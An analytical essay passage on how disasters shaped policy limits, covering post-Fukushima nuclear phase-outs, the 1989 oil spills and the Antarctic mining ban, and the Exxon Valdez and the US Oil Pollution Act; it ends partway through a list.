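Switzerland's energy minister suspended the three applications for new plants on 14 March 2011. The government decided on a gradual exit from nuclear power in May, and parliament agreed later that year. In November 2016, 54.2 per cent of voters rejected a Green proposal to close every reactor after 45 years. In May 2017, 58.2 per cent approved an energy law that banned new plants and let existing ones run for as long as the regulator considered them safe. As in 1990, the Swiss accepted a limit on future reactors but refused to give up the ones they had. The 2017 law also subsidised renewable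 power, so the vote was not solely about the ban. Only one reactor has closed since, Mühleberg in 2019, after its owner decided that upgrading it would not be profitable.

In all these countries, the accident affected an existing limit on nuclear power, or at least an existing dispute about it. Britain and the United States, which had no phase-out to revive, reviewed the safety of their plants and continued to use nuclear power. China stopped approving new reactors in March 2011 and resumed in October 2012. In 2012 France elected a president who had promised to cut the nuclear share of its electricity from about 75 per cent to 50, but later governments postponed that target and then dropped it.

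### Japan and Taiwan

Japan never banned nuclear power, but its 54 reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, went out of service one at a time. Japanese reactors must stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident local leaders would not agree to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer and ran until September 2013, after which Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

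Japan's government proposed in September 2012 to end nuclear power during the 2030s, but it lost office in December and its successor abandoned the plan. Procedural requirements have limited nuclear power instead. A new, more independent regulator issued stricter standards in 2013, and every reactor had to meet them before restarting. Companies also need the consent of the prefecture and the host town, by custom rather than by statute, and residents have won several court orders against particular reactors. The first restart under the new rules came in August 2015, at Sendai in the south-west.

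Taiwan's leaders had been fighting over nuclear power since the 1980s, and a 2002 law set a "nuclear-free homeland" as a goal. After Fukushima, mass protests led the government to mothball a nearly finished fourth plant in 2014. Tsai Ing-wen won the presidency in 2016 on a promise to end nuclear power by 2025, and her party wrote the date into the Electricity Act the next year. Voters removed the date in a November 2018 referendum, with about 59 per cent in favour, but this had almost no effect because the government declined to renew the six working reactors' 40-year licences. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, stopped on 17 May 2025.

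Taiwan's case shows how little the wording of a law may matter when a restraint requires only that officials do nothing.

### How far opinion moved

The polling network WIN-Gallup International ran the broadest survey of the time, questioning about 34,000 people in 47 countries in March and April 2011. The pollsters asked people for their current view of nuclear power and the view they had held before the earthquake. By these answers, support fell from 57 to 49 per cent and opposition rose from 32 to 43 per cent. In Japan, support fell from 62 to 39 per cent. The earlier figures may be inaccurate, because people remember their old opinions badly.

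GlobeScan, polling for the BBC World Service later in 2011, compared its results with a survey from 2005. Opposition to building new reactors had risen from 73 to 90 per cent in Germany and from 66 to 83 per cent in France, while support in Britain had risen slightly, from 33 to 37 per cent. The surveys were six years apart, so the accident cannot account for all of the change in either direction.

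Panel studies, which question the same people twice, are better for this purpose. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) reports on 463 Swiss people surveyed in the autumn of 2010 and again after the accident. Acceptance fell on average, but people's earlier views strongly predicted their later ones. *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2015) uses much larger household panels from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Worry about the environment rose significantly among Germans, and so did support for the Greens. In the other two countries, the Greens gained only among people who lived near a reactor.

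Germans then became less worried, and the authors think the closures helped, since worry fell most among groups such as Green voters and people living near the oldest reactors. If they are right, limiting a technology can reduce the public alarm that led to the limit.

The change in opinion lasted much longer in some countries than in others. An Ipsos MORI poll found 36 per cent of Britons in favour of new reactors in June 2011 and 50 per cent in December, roughly the level before the accident. In Japan, opponents of restarting reactors outnumbered supporters for more than a decade. The *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper's poll of February 2022 found 47 per cent opposed and 38 per cent in favour. A year later, 42 per cent were opposed and 51 per cent in favour. Between the two polls, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Japanese electricity bills had soared. The shift was too fast to be explained by forgetting,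 so people probably still remembered the accident but had become more concerned about the price of electricity.

### What the closures cost

Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what replaced the electricity from Germany's closed reactors and whom that harmed. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from German power plants to predict how each would have run between 2011 and 2017 if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and net imports made up most of the shortfall. The researchers then estimated who breathed the extra pollution and applied standard estimates of how pollution raises death rates. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year, the largest part of a total annual cost of 12 billion dollars. In the published version, they estimated the annual cost at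 3 to 8 billion euros. They conclude that the benefit from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was much smaller than these costs.

Defenders of the phase-out have a good objection to the model's assumption that Germany would have built the same wind and solar power with or without the closures. The closures and the expansion of renewables were parts of one political bargain, and a country with twelve more years of nuclear power might have built less wind and solar. Defenders also argue, less convincingly, that nobody can price a meltdown. That is true, but only a very high probability of disaster would close the gap between the phase-out's estimated costs and benefits. Any estimate of what Fukushima cost should also account for the fact that most of the reactors closed in 2011 were old and would have shut within a few years under the 2002 law.

 

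That shrinks the part of the cost that belongs to the accident, though not the cost of closing reactors before coal plants.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, argue that Japan's reactor shutdowns led to deaths by raising electricity prices. Imported fossil fuels replaced nuclear power and pushed up prices, by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Their working paper estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 it attributed to the evacuation. Officials have since linked more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the whole disaster, which weakens the comparison, but the 21 cities hold only 28 per cent of Japan's population.

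*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) also finds that saving electricity caused deaths, but gives a different explanation of how. It compares regions with different government savings targets and finds the extra deaths mainly on extremely hot days, when people had turned off their air conditioning. Official appeals accounted for most of the drop in consumption, and prices for much less. If this is right, some of those deaths resulted from how Japan handled the shortage, and different advice to old people might have prevented them.

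### The gas crisis of 2022

Few people connected these harms with the phase-outs. Deaths from coal smoke, like deaths from radiation, are mostly estimated from statistics rather than identified one by one, and they don't prompt referendums. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was easier to notice because it raised household bills. Russia had supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's imported gas in 2021. It cut deliveries through the summer of 2022, and in August European gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level. The crisis was a clear case of an opposing shock, and it came just as Germany and Belgium were due to close their last reactors.

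Germany had three nuclear plants left, which were due to close on 31 December 2022. The Greens were now in government, and in March 2022 the ministries they ran advised against an extension. The plants had little fuel left, had skipped a major safety review because they were about to close, and could replace little of the country's gas, which mostly heated homes and factories. The liberals in the coalition wanted to keep the plants running for years. In October the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, settled the dispute by ordering that all three be allowed to run until 15 April 2023, without new fuel. They closed on that day. An Infratest dimap poll that month found that 59 per cent of Germans thought closing them was the wrong decision.

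The German phase-out survived its hardest test even though most of the public opposed it, because the politicians in charge had built their careers on it. The companies had also spent a decade preparing to close their plants, and they no longer had the fuel or wanted to keep running them.

Belgium passed its phase-out law at about the same time, in 2003, but acted differently. In 2015 it relaxed the law to give two old reactors ten more years. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that after the invasion the government opened talks with the operator, Electrabel, to run the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, until 2035. To get Electrabel's agreement, the state took a half share in the two reactors and assumed responsibility for the nuclear waste in return for 15 billion euros.

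Elsewhere the crisis affected plans for nuclear power more than the existing plants. In August 2022 Japan's prime minister called for faster restarts and a new generation of reactors. That month a Swiss committee launched a popular initiative, "Stop the Blackout", against the ban on new plants.

### The position in December 2026

Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025 by a large majority, along with the ban on new reactors. Two more old reactors still closed in September and December of that year, which left only the two with extended lives. The government wants to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones, from Electrabel's parent company, Engie. According to World Nuclear News, the two sides still disagree about the price and have set themselves a deadline of 12 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of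 Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the prime minister has draft laws ready for a compulsory takeover if the talks fail.

Italy's parliament has also voted to return to nuclear power. The lower house passed the government's bill in June 2026, and the Senate gave it final approval on 23 September by 81 votes to 51. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the law authorises no power station and names no site, but gives the government twelve months to write the detailed rules. Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, lists the government's reasons as rising demand, climate targets and the insecurity exposed by the invasion of Ukraine. Ministers also say they want small modular reactors instead of the large ones used in the past. That distinction probably helps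 them justify departing from the referendum results, because the Constitutional Court held in 2012 that parliament may not restore what voters have repealed unless circumstances have changed.

Switzerland's ban on new nuclear power plants is still in force, and voters will decide on 28 February 2027 whether to lift it. Parliament narrowly agreed to lift it in June 2026. According to ee-news.ch's *Parlament* (2026), the lower house first voted by 100 to 97 to send the bill back for more work on financing, then reversed that decision three days later by 100 to 98. Opponents then collected about 131,800 signatures to force a popular vote. Both camps talk mostly about winter, when the country has to import about a fifth of the electricity it uses, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026).

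The campaign to keep the Swiss ban on new reactors is a useful test of anchoring. Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), the alliance's opening campaign statement, calls new reactors dangerous, but most of its argument is about money, delay and dependence on imported uranium. It quotes the head of production at BKW, the company that closed Mühleberg, as saying that new nuclear plants were not realistic in Switzerland under present conditions. Fukushima appears in the alliance's summary as a date, "15 years after". The ban's defenders evidently think that cost will persuade more voters than the accident.

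Japan has restarted 15 of the 33 reactors that could in principle run again. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, dates the most recent restart to January 2026, when the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned Fukushima Daiichi, started a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after almost 14 years. In July the government set targets for replacing old reactors, up to five by the 2040s and up to 14 by the 2050s. These are the first such figures since the accident, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

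Japan is still restarting its reactors slowly. GlobalData estimates that they produced 101 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Power Technology, *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData*, 2026), a little over a third of their 2010 output. In September 2026 the Chubu Electric Power Company withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after it emerged that the company had falsified earthquake data, and its president and chairman resigned. In November TEPCO postponed its second restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of a construction problem (Paraskova, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, 2026).

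Taiwan's position is the least settled. Four days before the last reactor, at Maanshan, stopped in May 2025, the opposition majority in the legislature changed the law so that plants could apply to run for another 20 years. In August, 74 per cent of voters in a referendum backed restarting Maanshan if the regulator found it safe, but the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. In November the economics ministry nevertheless accepted the state power company's finding that a restart was feasible. The safety inspections were expected to take up to two years, so any restart would come in 2027 or later.

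Germany has had no nuclear power since April 2023. The conservatives, who had opposed the final closures, returned to office in 2025 under Friedrich Merz, but their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats contained no plan to restart the reactors, which the owners are dismantling.

The legal limits in Belgium, Italy and Switzerland have lasted less well than one might expect. Reactor closures have lasted best, above all in Germany, where reopening the reactors would now mean rebuilding much of the plant. Taiwan stopped its last reactor too recently to need such rebuilding, so its phase-out is still reversible. Japan has no ban, but it has kept more than half of its usable reactors idle for 15 years because a restart needs the agreement of a regulator, a governor and sometimes a judge.

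Memories of Fukushima can't explain why German and Belgian nuclear policies diverged in 2022, since both countries had watched the disaster from the same distance. The repeals may also matter less than they seem to, because neither Belgium nor Italy has a new reactor under construction, and a company that wanted to build one would still need to find funding.

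## The 1989 oil spills and the ban on mining in Antarctica

Antarctica had no mines to close, whereas countries that turned against nuclear power had reactors to close or at least plans to drop. Nobody had found a deposit worth mining in Antarctica, but the governments that manage the continent spent most of the 1980s writing rules for mining it. They adopted the rules in June 1988, soon abandoned them, and in October 1991 agreed to ban mining altogether. The usual explanation is that two ships spilled oil in early 1989, one in Antarctica and one in Alaska, and that the damage turned governments against mining.

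### The minerals convention of 1988

Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway each claim part of Antarctica, and no country outside this group recognises the claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set the dispute aside, barred military activity and guaranteed freedom of research. The countries that do substantial research there, 22 of them by 1989, are the treaty's "consultative parties". They take decisions together, usually by consensus.

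The Antarctic Treaty did not mention minerals. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Polar Prospects* (1989), a report for the United States Congress, traces the issue to 1969, when companies began asking several governments about looking for oil off the Antarctic coast. Interest grew after the oil price rise of 1973. In 1977 the consultative parties called for voluntary restraint on exploration and mining as long as they were making progress on a set of rules. They adopted this weak moratorium without an accident to prompt them.

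Formal negotiations began in 1982. On 2 June 1988, in Wellington, the parties adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, or CRAMRA. It neither banned mining nor opened the continent to it. Instead it set different controls for three stages of work:

1. Prospecting meant surveys that were unlikely to do lasting harm. A company needed a member state to sponsor it, and that state was mainly responsible for supervising it.
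2. Exploration could begin only after a commission that included all the consultative parties had agreed, by consensus, to open the area. A smaller committee of four claimant states and six others then had to approve the company's permit by a two-thirds vote, with a majority in each group.
3. Development came last. A company that had explored an area had the sole right to exploit what it found there, but the committee would first review its plans. Readers of the text disagreed about what would happen if the committee could not agree on changes to them.

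*New Trends in the Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (Blay, 1992) reproduces further conditions. The parties had to judge that an activity would cause no significant harm to air, water, wildlife or climate, that the technology for safe operation existed, and that someone could respond effectively to an accident. Exploration also had to wait for a separate agreement on who would pay for damage.

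Because opening an area required consensus, any member of the commission could have kept the whole continent closed. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the convention in effect banned mining until everyone agreed otherwise. It did not expect an oil field or a metal mine for about three decades, if ever. Its main argument for the convention was that a major discovery made before there were any rules could set off an unregulated "gold rush" and break up the treaty system.

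Environmental groups distrusted the small area committees, which they expected to favour development. Their more basic worry was that rules for mining would make mining more likely. The Office lent this some support by reporting that American companies would have no interest in Antarctic minerals without a settled legal regime.

The convention needed 16 ratifications to take effect, and these had to include the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven claimants. Any one of those nine countries could therefore block it by not ratifying, including Australia, which claims 42 per cent of the continent, and France, which claims a much smaller part.

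### The two ships

On 28 January 1989 the *Bahía Paraíso*, an Argentine navy supply ship that also carried tourists, ran onto rocks about two kilometres from Palmer Station, an American research base on the Antarctic Peninsula. The tourists had just been sightseeing there. The rocks tore a nine-metre hole in the hull. NOAA's *M/V Bahia Paraiso; Palmer Station, Antarctica*, an incident record kept by the American ocean agency, lists 234 crew and 81 tourists, who all went ashore to the station.

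Kennicutt, McDonald and Sweet (1992), in *The Bahia Paraiso spill in Arthur Harbor, Anvers Island*, estimated that 600,000 litres of diesel escaped. Within four days the slick covered 100 square kilometres. Thousands of limpets died, perhaps half of the shore population within two kilometres of the wreck. The researchers estimated that fewer than 300 seabirds died over three weeks, nearly all penguins and shags, though they thought bad weather and scavengers might have hidden other deaths. Contamination in the limpets fell to little more than a tenth of its peak after six or seven weeks, because diesel evaporates and the waves flushed the harbour.

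Early reports made the damage sound worse than later research did. The Los Angeles Times' *Antarctic Oil Spill Staunched; Scientists Still Assessing Impact* reported that the spill had killed virtually all the young skuas in the area. Kennicutt and colleagues later attributed the skuas' breeding failure that season to natural causes. *Bahia Paraiso* (2009), by the French pollution research centre Cedre, still calls the spill one of the worst ecological disasters in Antarctic history. Both descriptions may be right, since Antarctica had seen so few oil spills that one could do less damage than first reported and still rank among the worst.

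On 24 March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and, according to *Scientific American*, spilled 42 million litres of crude oil, about 70 times as much as the *Bahía Paraíso* had.

Neither ship had anything to do with Antarctic mining, and a mining ban would not have prevented either accident. Campaigners argued by analogy that oil from Antarctic wells would have to leave by tanker, through ice and storms, and that the Alaska spill had shown what could happen when a tanker ran aground in a cold and remote place.

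### Who objected, and when

The order of events is the simplest test of the usual story:

- 6 June 1988: Paul Keating, Australia's treasurer, wrote to a fellow minister with objections to the convention, four days after its adoption.
- 21 November 1988: The Australian press reported that Keating was warning against signing.
- 25 November 1988: The convention opened for signature. Nine countries signed that day and the United States five days later. Australia and France did not.
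- 28 January 1989: The *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground.
- 24 March 1989: The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.
- 12 April 1989: Australian officials were still advising their environment minister to support the convention.
- 20 April 1989: Michel Rocard, the French prime minister, voiced doubts about it, and within two days newspapers were reporting that France wanted new negotiations.
- 29 April 1989: Newspapers reported that John Howard, Australia's opposition leader, was against Antarctic mining.
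- 4–5 May 1989: The press reported that Keating wanted Antarctica to become a "world park", and then that Prime Minister Bob Hawke favoured a mining ban.
- 13 May 1989: Green independents won five seats in Tasmania's state election.
- 22 May 1989: The Australian cabinet decided not to sign.

Keating began objecting to the convention almost eight months before the first spill, and his objections at first had little to do with the environment. His department was worried about revenue and about the convention's rules against subsidies. The Australian mining industry also disliked strict international rules on mining anywhere, according to Dodds (2021) in *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty 30th anniversary*. Some of the first Australians to oppose the convention therefore did not object to mining itself. Keating had taken up the environmental case by May 1989, and he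 later claimed to have raised the subject with Rocard in Paris in the autumn of 1988. In his letter from the time, he wrote only that he had explained Australia's policy and his personal views on minerals.

The environmental campaign began long before the convention. A world conference on national parks proposed making Antarctica a world park in 1972, and Greenpeace set up a small base there in 1987 to promote the idea. The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*, an article from an Australian policy institute, explains that environmental groups gave up on the park during the negotiations and worked to strengthen the convention's safeguards instead. After the governments adopted the text, opposition to all mining grew much louder.

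In France the best-known opponent was Jacques Cousteau, the underwater explorer and film-maker. Shortis (2015), in *Who can resist this guy?*, gives him a "pivotal role" in defeating the convention, and Dodds writes that people widely believed he had heavily influenced the French government. Cousteau, too, was interested in the question before the spills. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a letter to him, dated 19 September 1988, from a researcher at an environmental institute about the convention's protections. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in March 1989, he had a much more vivid argument. Shortis describes how he and the world park campaigners invoked the spill, with Cousteau asking an audience to picture the same thing in Antarctica.

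Hawke's Labor government was proud of its environmental record and had to face an election by 1990. According to The Strategist, the Alaskan spill increased the pressure on him and spurred Howard, the opposition leader, to oppose signing. Keating was Hawke's rival and expected to succeed him as prime minister. By early May, both Howard and Keating were presenting themselves as more committed to protecting Antarctica than Hawke was. Pursuit's *When Australia's first environment ambassador helped save Antarctica from mining* describes the issue as a chance for Hawke to win domestic support.

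The Tasmanian election probably mattered less than people have assumed, because the press had been reporting Hawke's preference for a ban more than a week before the vote. Politicians in Canberra surely saw the Greens' success, as Dodds notes, and it may have stopped anyone in the cabinet from arguing Hawke out of a ban.

### What Hawke said about the spills

On 22 May Hawke explained the decision to reporters alongside Gareth Evans, the foreign minister, and Graham Richardson, the environment minister. When a reporter asked what had changed the cabinet's mind, Hawke mainly cited legal advice. The government wanted to be firmly against mining, and its lawyers had advised that it could not sign a convention on mining while reserving the right to block all mining.

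Hawke (1989), in *Transcript of Joint News Conference with Senator the Hon Gareth Evans QC*, mentioned the Alaskan spill twice while explaining the decision, but did not mention the *Bahía Paraíso*. He said governments increasingly felt a duty to protect fragile environments, and that this feeling had been "enhanced more recently by the disastrous oil spill in Alaska". Both times he was explaining why other countries might now listen to Australia, so he used the spill more as evidence that opinion was changing than as evidence that mining was dangerous. In Kingdon's terms, Hawke thought a policy window had opened.

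His colleague Richardson said that he had favoured signing the convention, although he thought it "a pretty marginal decision". Evans, another colleague, still believed that the convention was better than nothing. When asked whether France's change of position was the main reason for his own, Evans called it "a relevant factor" and then returned to the legal problem.

Later that year, in a speech in Hobart, Hawke set out the case against mining at greater length. He argued that no rules or technology could rule out accidents, and said that recent minor spills at two American research stations showed how hard it was to prevent mishaps even without mining. He did not cite either of the large spills. He also denied having acted for short-term electoral reasons, so people were evidently accusing him of it.

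Hawke later remembered the decision as simpler than it was. In *It's time Australia led the world again to protect Antarctica*, Stephens (2016) repeats Hawke's account of hearing that Australia would have to ratify a treaty on mining the last pristine continent and thinking, "No bloody way." This account omits both the spills and Keating's ten months of letters. It is weaker evidence than the press conference because Hawke and Keating both spent years claiming the credit.

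### From refusal to a ban

Australia's refusal blocked the convention but did not ban mining. It left in place the voluntary restraint of 1977, which the parties had made conditional on progress towards the rules that Australia was now rejecting. When a reporter asked Hawke about this danger at the press conference, he replied that every strategy had risks and that there was time to persuade people.

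New Zealand's government was appalled, as its diplomat Christopher Beeby had chaired the negotiations. Hawke visited Paris, London and Washington in June 1989 and got a friendly hearing only in Paris. Even the French government did not commit itself until August, when Rocard and Hawke issued a joint statement calling for a full system of environmental protection without mining.

In July a junior British foreign minister told parliament that the government still intended to ratify the convention and would consider other protections only if they did not undermine it (Hansard, 1989). Parliament passed the law needed for ratification that summer. British officials argued that the world's demand for resources was growing, that the convention was the best defence against unregulated mining, and that nobody could negotiate an outright ban.

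The American government also rejected Hawke's proposal. In September the Office of Technology Assessment recommended ratifying the convention after considering both spills. It agreed that a spill like the one in Alaska could do lasting harm on an Antarctic coast, and that the *Bahía Paraíso* had shown the treaty parties were unprepared to clean up oil. But it concluded that the parties needed safer ships, better pollution control and rules on liability, which suited the accidents much better than a mining ban did.

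The consultative parties met in Paris in October 1989 and agreed to hold a special meeting the next year. Australia and France gained supporters, including Belgium, Italy, West Germany and India. Dodds describes three proposals at the special meeting, which opened in Viña del Mar, Chile, in November 1990. Australia and France wanted a new convention, New Zealand had drafted a protocol to the existing treaty, and Britain, Norway and the United States offered an outline for a different protocol. A protocol was quicker to negotiate, and the delegates could add detailed annexes later. By December they had outlined a protocol. They accepted that it should ban mining but had not agreed how firmly, and some still hoped to keep CRAMRA alongside it.

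Britain gave way first. Margaret Thatcher, a fervent supporter of the convention, left office in November 1990, and Dodds suggests that her successor, John Major, found it easier to change position. By April 1991 the Australian government believed that Britain was ready to accept a permanent ban. In June the United States objected that the draft made the ban too hard to lift, and a session meant to complete the agreement ended without one. Environmental groups protested, and Australia, Japan and the Soviet Union wrote to President George H. W. Bush. On 3 July he announced that the United States would sign, after a compromise on how the ban could be lifted.

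The parties adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty in Madrid on 4 October 1991. Article 7 of this Madrid Protocol reads: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban applies throughout the treaty area, south of 60 degrees south, and has no expiry date. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, lifting the ban before 2048 would require the agreement of every consultative party; after that, a review conference could propose lifting it, but three quarters of the parties, including all those of 1991, would have to ratify the change, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force.

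The formal talks took less than a year, partly because the negotiators, like the drafters of the 1986 nuclear accident conventions, had earlier work to build on. Blay finds it ironic that a protocol banning mining originated in a convention that permitted it. Several of CRAMRA's environmental tests, such as those on air and water quality, endangered species and wilderness areas, reappear in the protocol in almost the same words, as standards for all human activity on the continent.

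### Weighing the spills

Efforts to restrict mining in Antarctica began before the 1989 spills, although people understandably credit the spills with creating the ban. The parties had been holding back from mining since 1977, CRAMRA would have let any one of them keep the continent closed, and both Keating and the environmental groups were opposing the convention before January 1989. By then nobody was proposing unrestricted mining, and the debate was about how strict the limit should be.

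The differences between countries also fit this view poorly. The *Exxon Valdez* polluted the American coast, and the *Bahía Paraíso* sank next to an American base, yet the United States was among the last to accept a ban. Argentina, which owned the *Bahía Paraíso*, signed CRAMRA after the wreck, as did Chile and Britain. Britain and the United States eventually accepted the ban largely because the convention could not take effect without Australia and France, and because they cared more about keeping the treaty system together than about mining. Dodds says that Britain signed the ban as much to restore consensus as to save Antarctica.

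The Alaskan spill may well still have tipped the decision in Australia, where it was already close. Keating had objected for months without persuading the foreign minister, but the government reversed itself within two months of the *Exxon Valdez* accident. The Strategist connects the spill directly with Howard's opposition and the pressure on Hawke, and Hawke cited it on the day of the reversal. Birkland's work on visible damage helps explain why Hawke named the Alaskan spill, after television viewers had seen its oil-covered birds and beaches for weeks, rather than the smaller spill in Antarctica.

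Rocard changed his position in the same two months, which makes it hard to separate his influence from the Alaskan spill's. His change meant that Australia would not be alone in refusing, which matters a great deal to a government about to offend its closest allies. On 12 April, nearly three weeks after the spill but eight days before Rocard spoke, Australian officials were still recommending the convention. That suggests the French announcement may have mattered more, at least to them. But Cousteau was using the spill to campaign in these months, so part of the French influence may have come from the spill.

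Hawke may instead have decided for other reasons and found the spill useful afterwards. The legal advice, the rivalry with Keating and the competition for green votes could explain the refusal without the spill, and his Hobart speech made the whole case against mining without mentioning either large spill. However, the competition for green votes isn't really separate from the spill, since it arose partly from voters' alarm about the environment, and in April and May 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* was one cause of that alarm.

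The *Exxon Valdez* spill probably helped tip an already close Australian decision against CRAMRA. Without the spill, Australia might have refused later or not at all. Under the definition used for the other cases, the spill therefore helped to found the ban. But it was one of several causes, and it had this effect only because CRAMRA gave Australia a veto. If CRAMRA had needed 16 ratifications from any of the parties, it might well have taken effect without Australia.

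The *Bahía Paraíso* probably did less for the mining ban than for the rest of the protocol. At a preparatory meeting in Paris in May 1989, several governments proposed better environmental protection in response to the wreck, waste at research stations, tourism and a French airstrip built in a penguin colony. The protocol requires plans for environmental emergencies, and one of its annexes restricts what ships may discharge. Governments took much longer to agree on who pays for an accident like the wreck than to ban mining, an industry that did not exist in Antarctica. They agreed on a liability annex only in 2005, and in 2021 Dodds counted eleven governments, including those of Argentina and the United States, that had yet to approve it.

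### The ban since 1991

The protocol took effect on 14 January 1998, after all 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it. In 2016, 25 years after the protocol was signed, the parties declared their "strong and unequivocal commitment" to the mining ban.

The ban's defenders seldom rely on the spills. The Australian Antarctic Program, which runs the Australian government's work on the continent, mentions neither ship in its history of the ban. It says that people increasingly questioned whether mining was compatible with protecting Antarctica. The Strategist and Dodds, both writing for the protocol's thirtieth anniversary in 2021, name the *Exxon Valdez* as one of the pressures on governments in 1989 but leave out the *Bahía Paraíso*. They defend the protocol today on the grounds of diplomacy, wilderness and keeping the peace. The spills therefore do little to support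 the ban now, though they are still part of the account of how it began.

The ban has also needed little defending because no shock has put serious pressure on it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1989 that mining would be unattractive because most of the land is under thick ice, the sea floor near the coast is three to six times deeper than the world average, and only an exceptional deposit would repay the cost. The energy crisis of 2022 put pressure on the nuclear phase-outs because a reactor kept open could supply electricity the next winter. An Antarctic oil field would take decades to produce anything, so governments that needed energy quickly have had no reason to want one. A large discovery would test the ban much more severely.

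As of December 2026 the ban is still in force, but the treaty system around it is under more strain than in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and China had little influence in Antarctica. In 2021 The Strategist complained that Russia and China were blocking consensus on new marine protected areas, and the title of its 2026 article, *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing*, is gloomier still. So far, though, the same need for consensus has helped preserve the ban, because no country can lift it alone.

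## Exxon Valdez and the limits on oil drilling and shipping in the United States

The *Exxon Valdez* spill, which helped turn Australia against mining in Antarctica, had more direct effects in the United States. Congress rewrote the law on oil tankers, a bill to allow drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge stalled, and opposition to drilling off the coasts grew. The tanker law is still in force, but the president's ban on new coastal leases ended in 2008 and the ban on drilling in the refuge ended in 2017. The shock and the country were the same in all three cases, so something else must explain why the limits lasted for such different lengths of time.

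Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound. It had left the shipping lanes to avoid icebergs, according to the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*. Exxon at first mostly blamed the captain, who had been drinking, but Ground Truth Alaska's *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* also lists a tired crew and broken equipment, and notes that courts found the company at fault. The oil reached about 2,100 kilometres of shoreline and killed an estimated 250,000 seabirds and 2,800 sea otters, according to NOAA's *Exxon Valdez*. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023) ranks the spill only 35th by volume among tanker spills since 1967, so its size alone can't explain its political effect.

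### The Oil Pollution Act

Congress held its first hearings on a comprehensive oil spill law in 1975. A few months after the Alaskan spill, Walter Jones, who chaired the House committee in charge of the bill, wrote its history in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989). By his count, the House had passed a version in five Congresses. The Senate had passed its own version twice, but the two chambers had never agreed. They disagreed mainly over whether federal law should override the states' liability laws and clean-up funds.

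Large spills during those years did not end the deadlock. In December 1976 the *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Massachusetts and spilled about three quarters as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* later would. The *Amoco Cadiz* spill off Brittany in 1978 was six times the size of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Congress nearly passed an oil spill law in 1980, but by then the chemical waste buried at Love Canal, in New York State, had drawn attention to hazardous waste. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions from a joint bill, and Congress passed the rest as a hazardous waste law. Jones complains that this law even took the oil bill's nickname, "Superfund".

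These failures count against any simple version of Kingdon's account, because Congress had a recognised problem and a ready proposal for more than a decade. The Reagan administration's opposition from 1981 to 1984 explains some of the delay, but the bill also failed under presidents who were more favourable to it.

Jones introduced the bill again on 16 March 1989, eight days before the spill, according to a NOAA timeline. Its prospects were poor. *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, a legal analysis from the time, calls a comprehensive law "an unlikely development" before the accident and describes the dispute over state law as insurmountable. Even after the spill, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 in June 1989 to override state liability laws. The negotiators took another year to let the states keep them. Both chambers then passed the final bill unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush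 signed it on 18 August 1990.

The *Exxon Valdez* spill counts as the origin of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, though it probably wasn't enough on its own. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous vote partly to three other spills, which took place within 24 hours of one another in Rhode Island, Delaware and Texas in June 1989. These made it harder to dismiss the Alaskan spill as a freak accident.

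The Oil Pollution Act did three main things:

- **Liability.** Whoever spills oil must pay for the clean-up, the harm to wildlife and other people's lost income. The Act limits the total, but the limit disappears if the spiller was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule that would have prevented the spill. For large tankers the limit rose from 150 dollars per ton of the ship's size to 1,200. A fund financed by a tax on oil covers costs above the limit.
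- **Response plans.** Tankers and many oil facilities may not handle oil without a plan for the worst spill they could cause, including contracts for the equipment and crews to deal with it.
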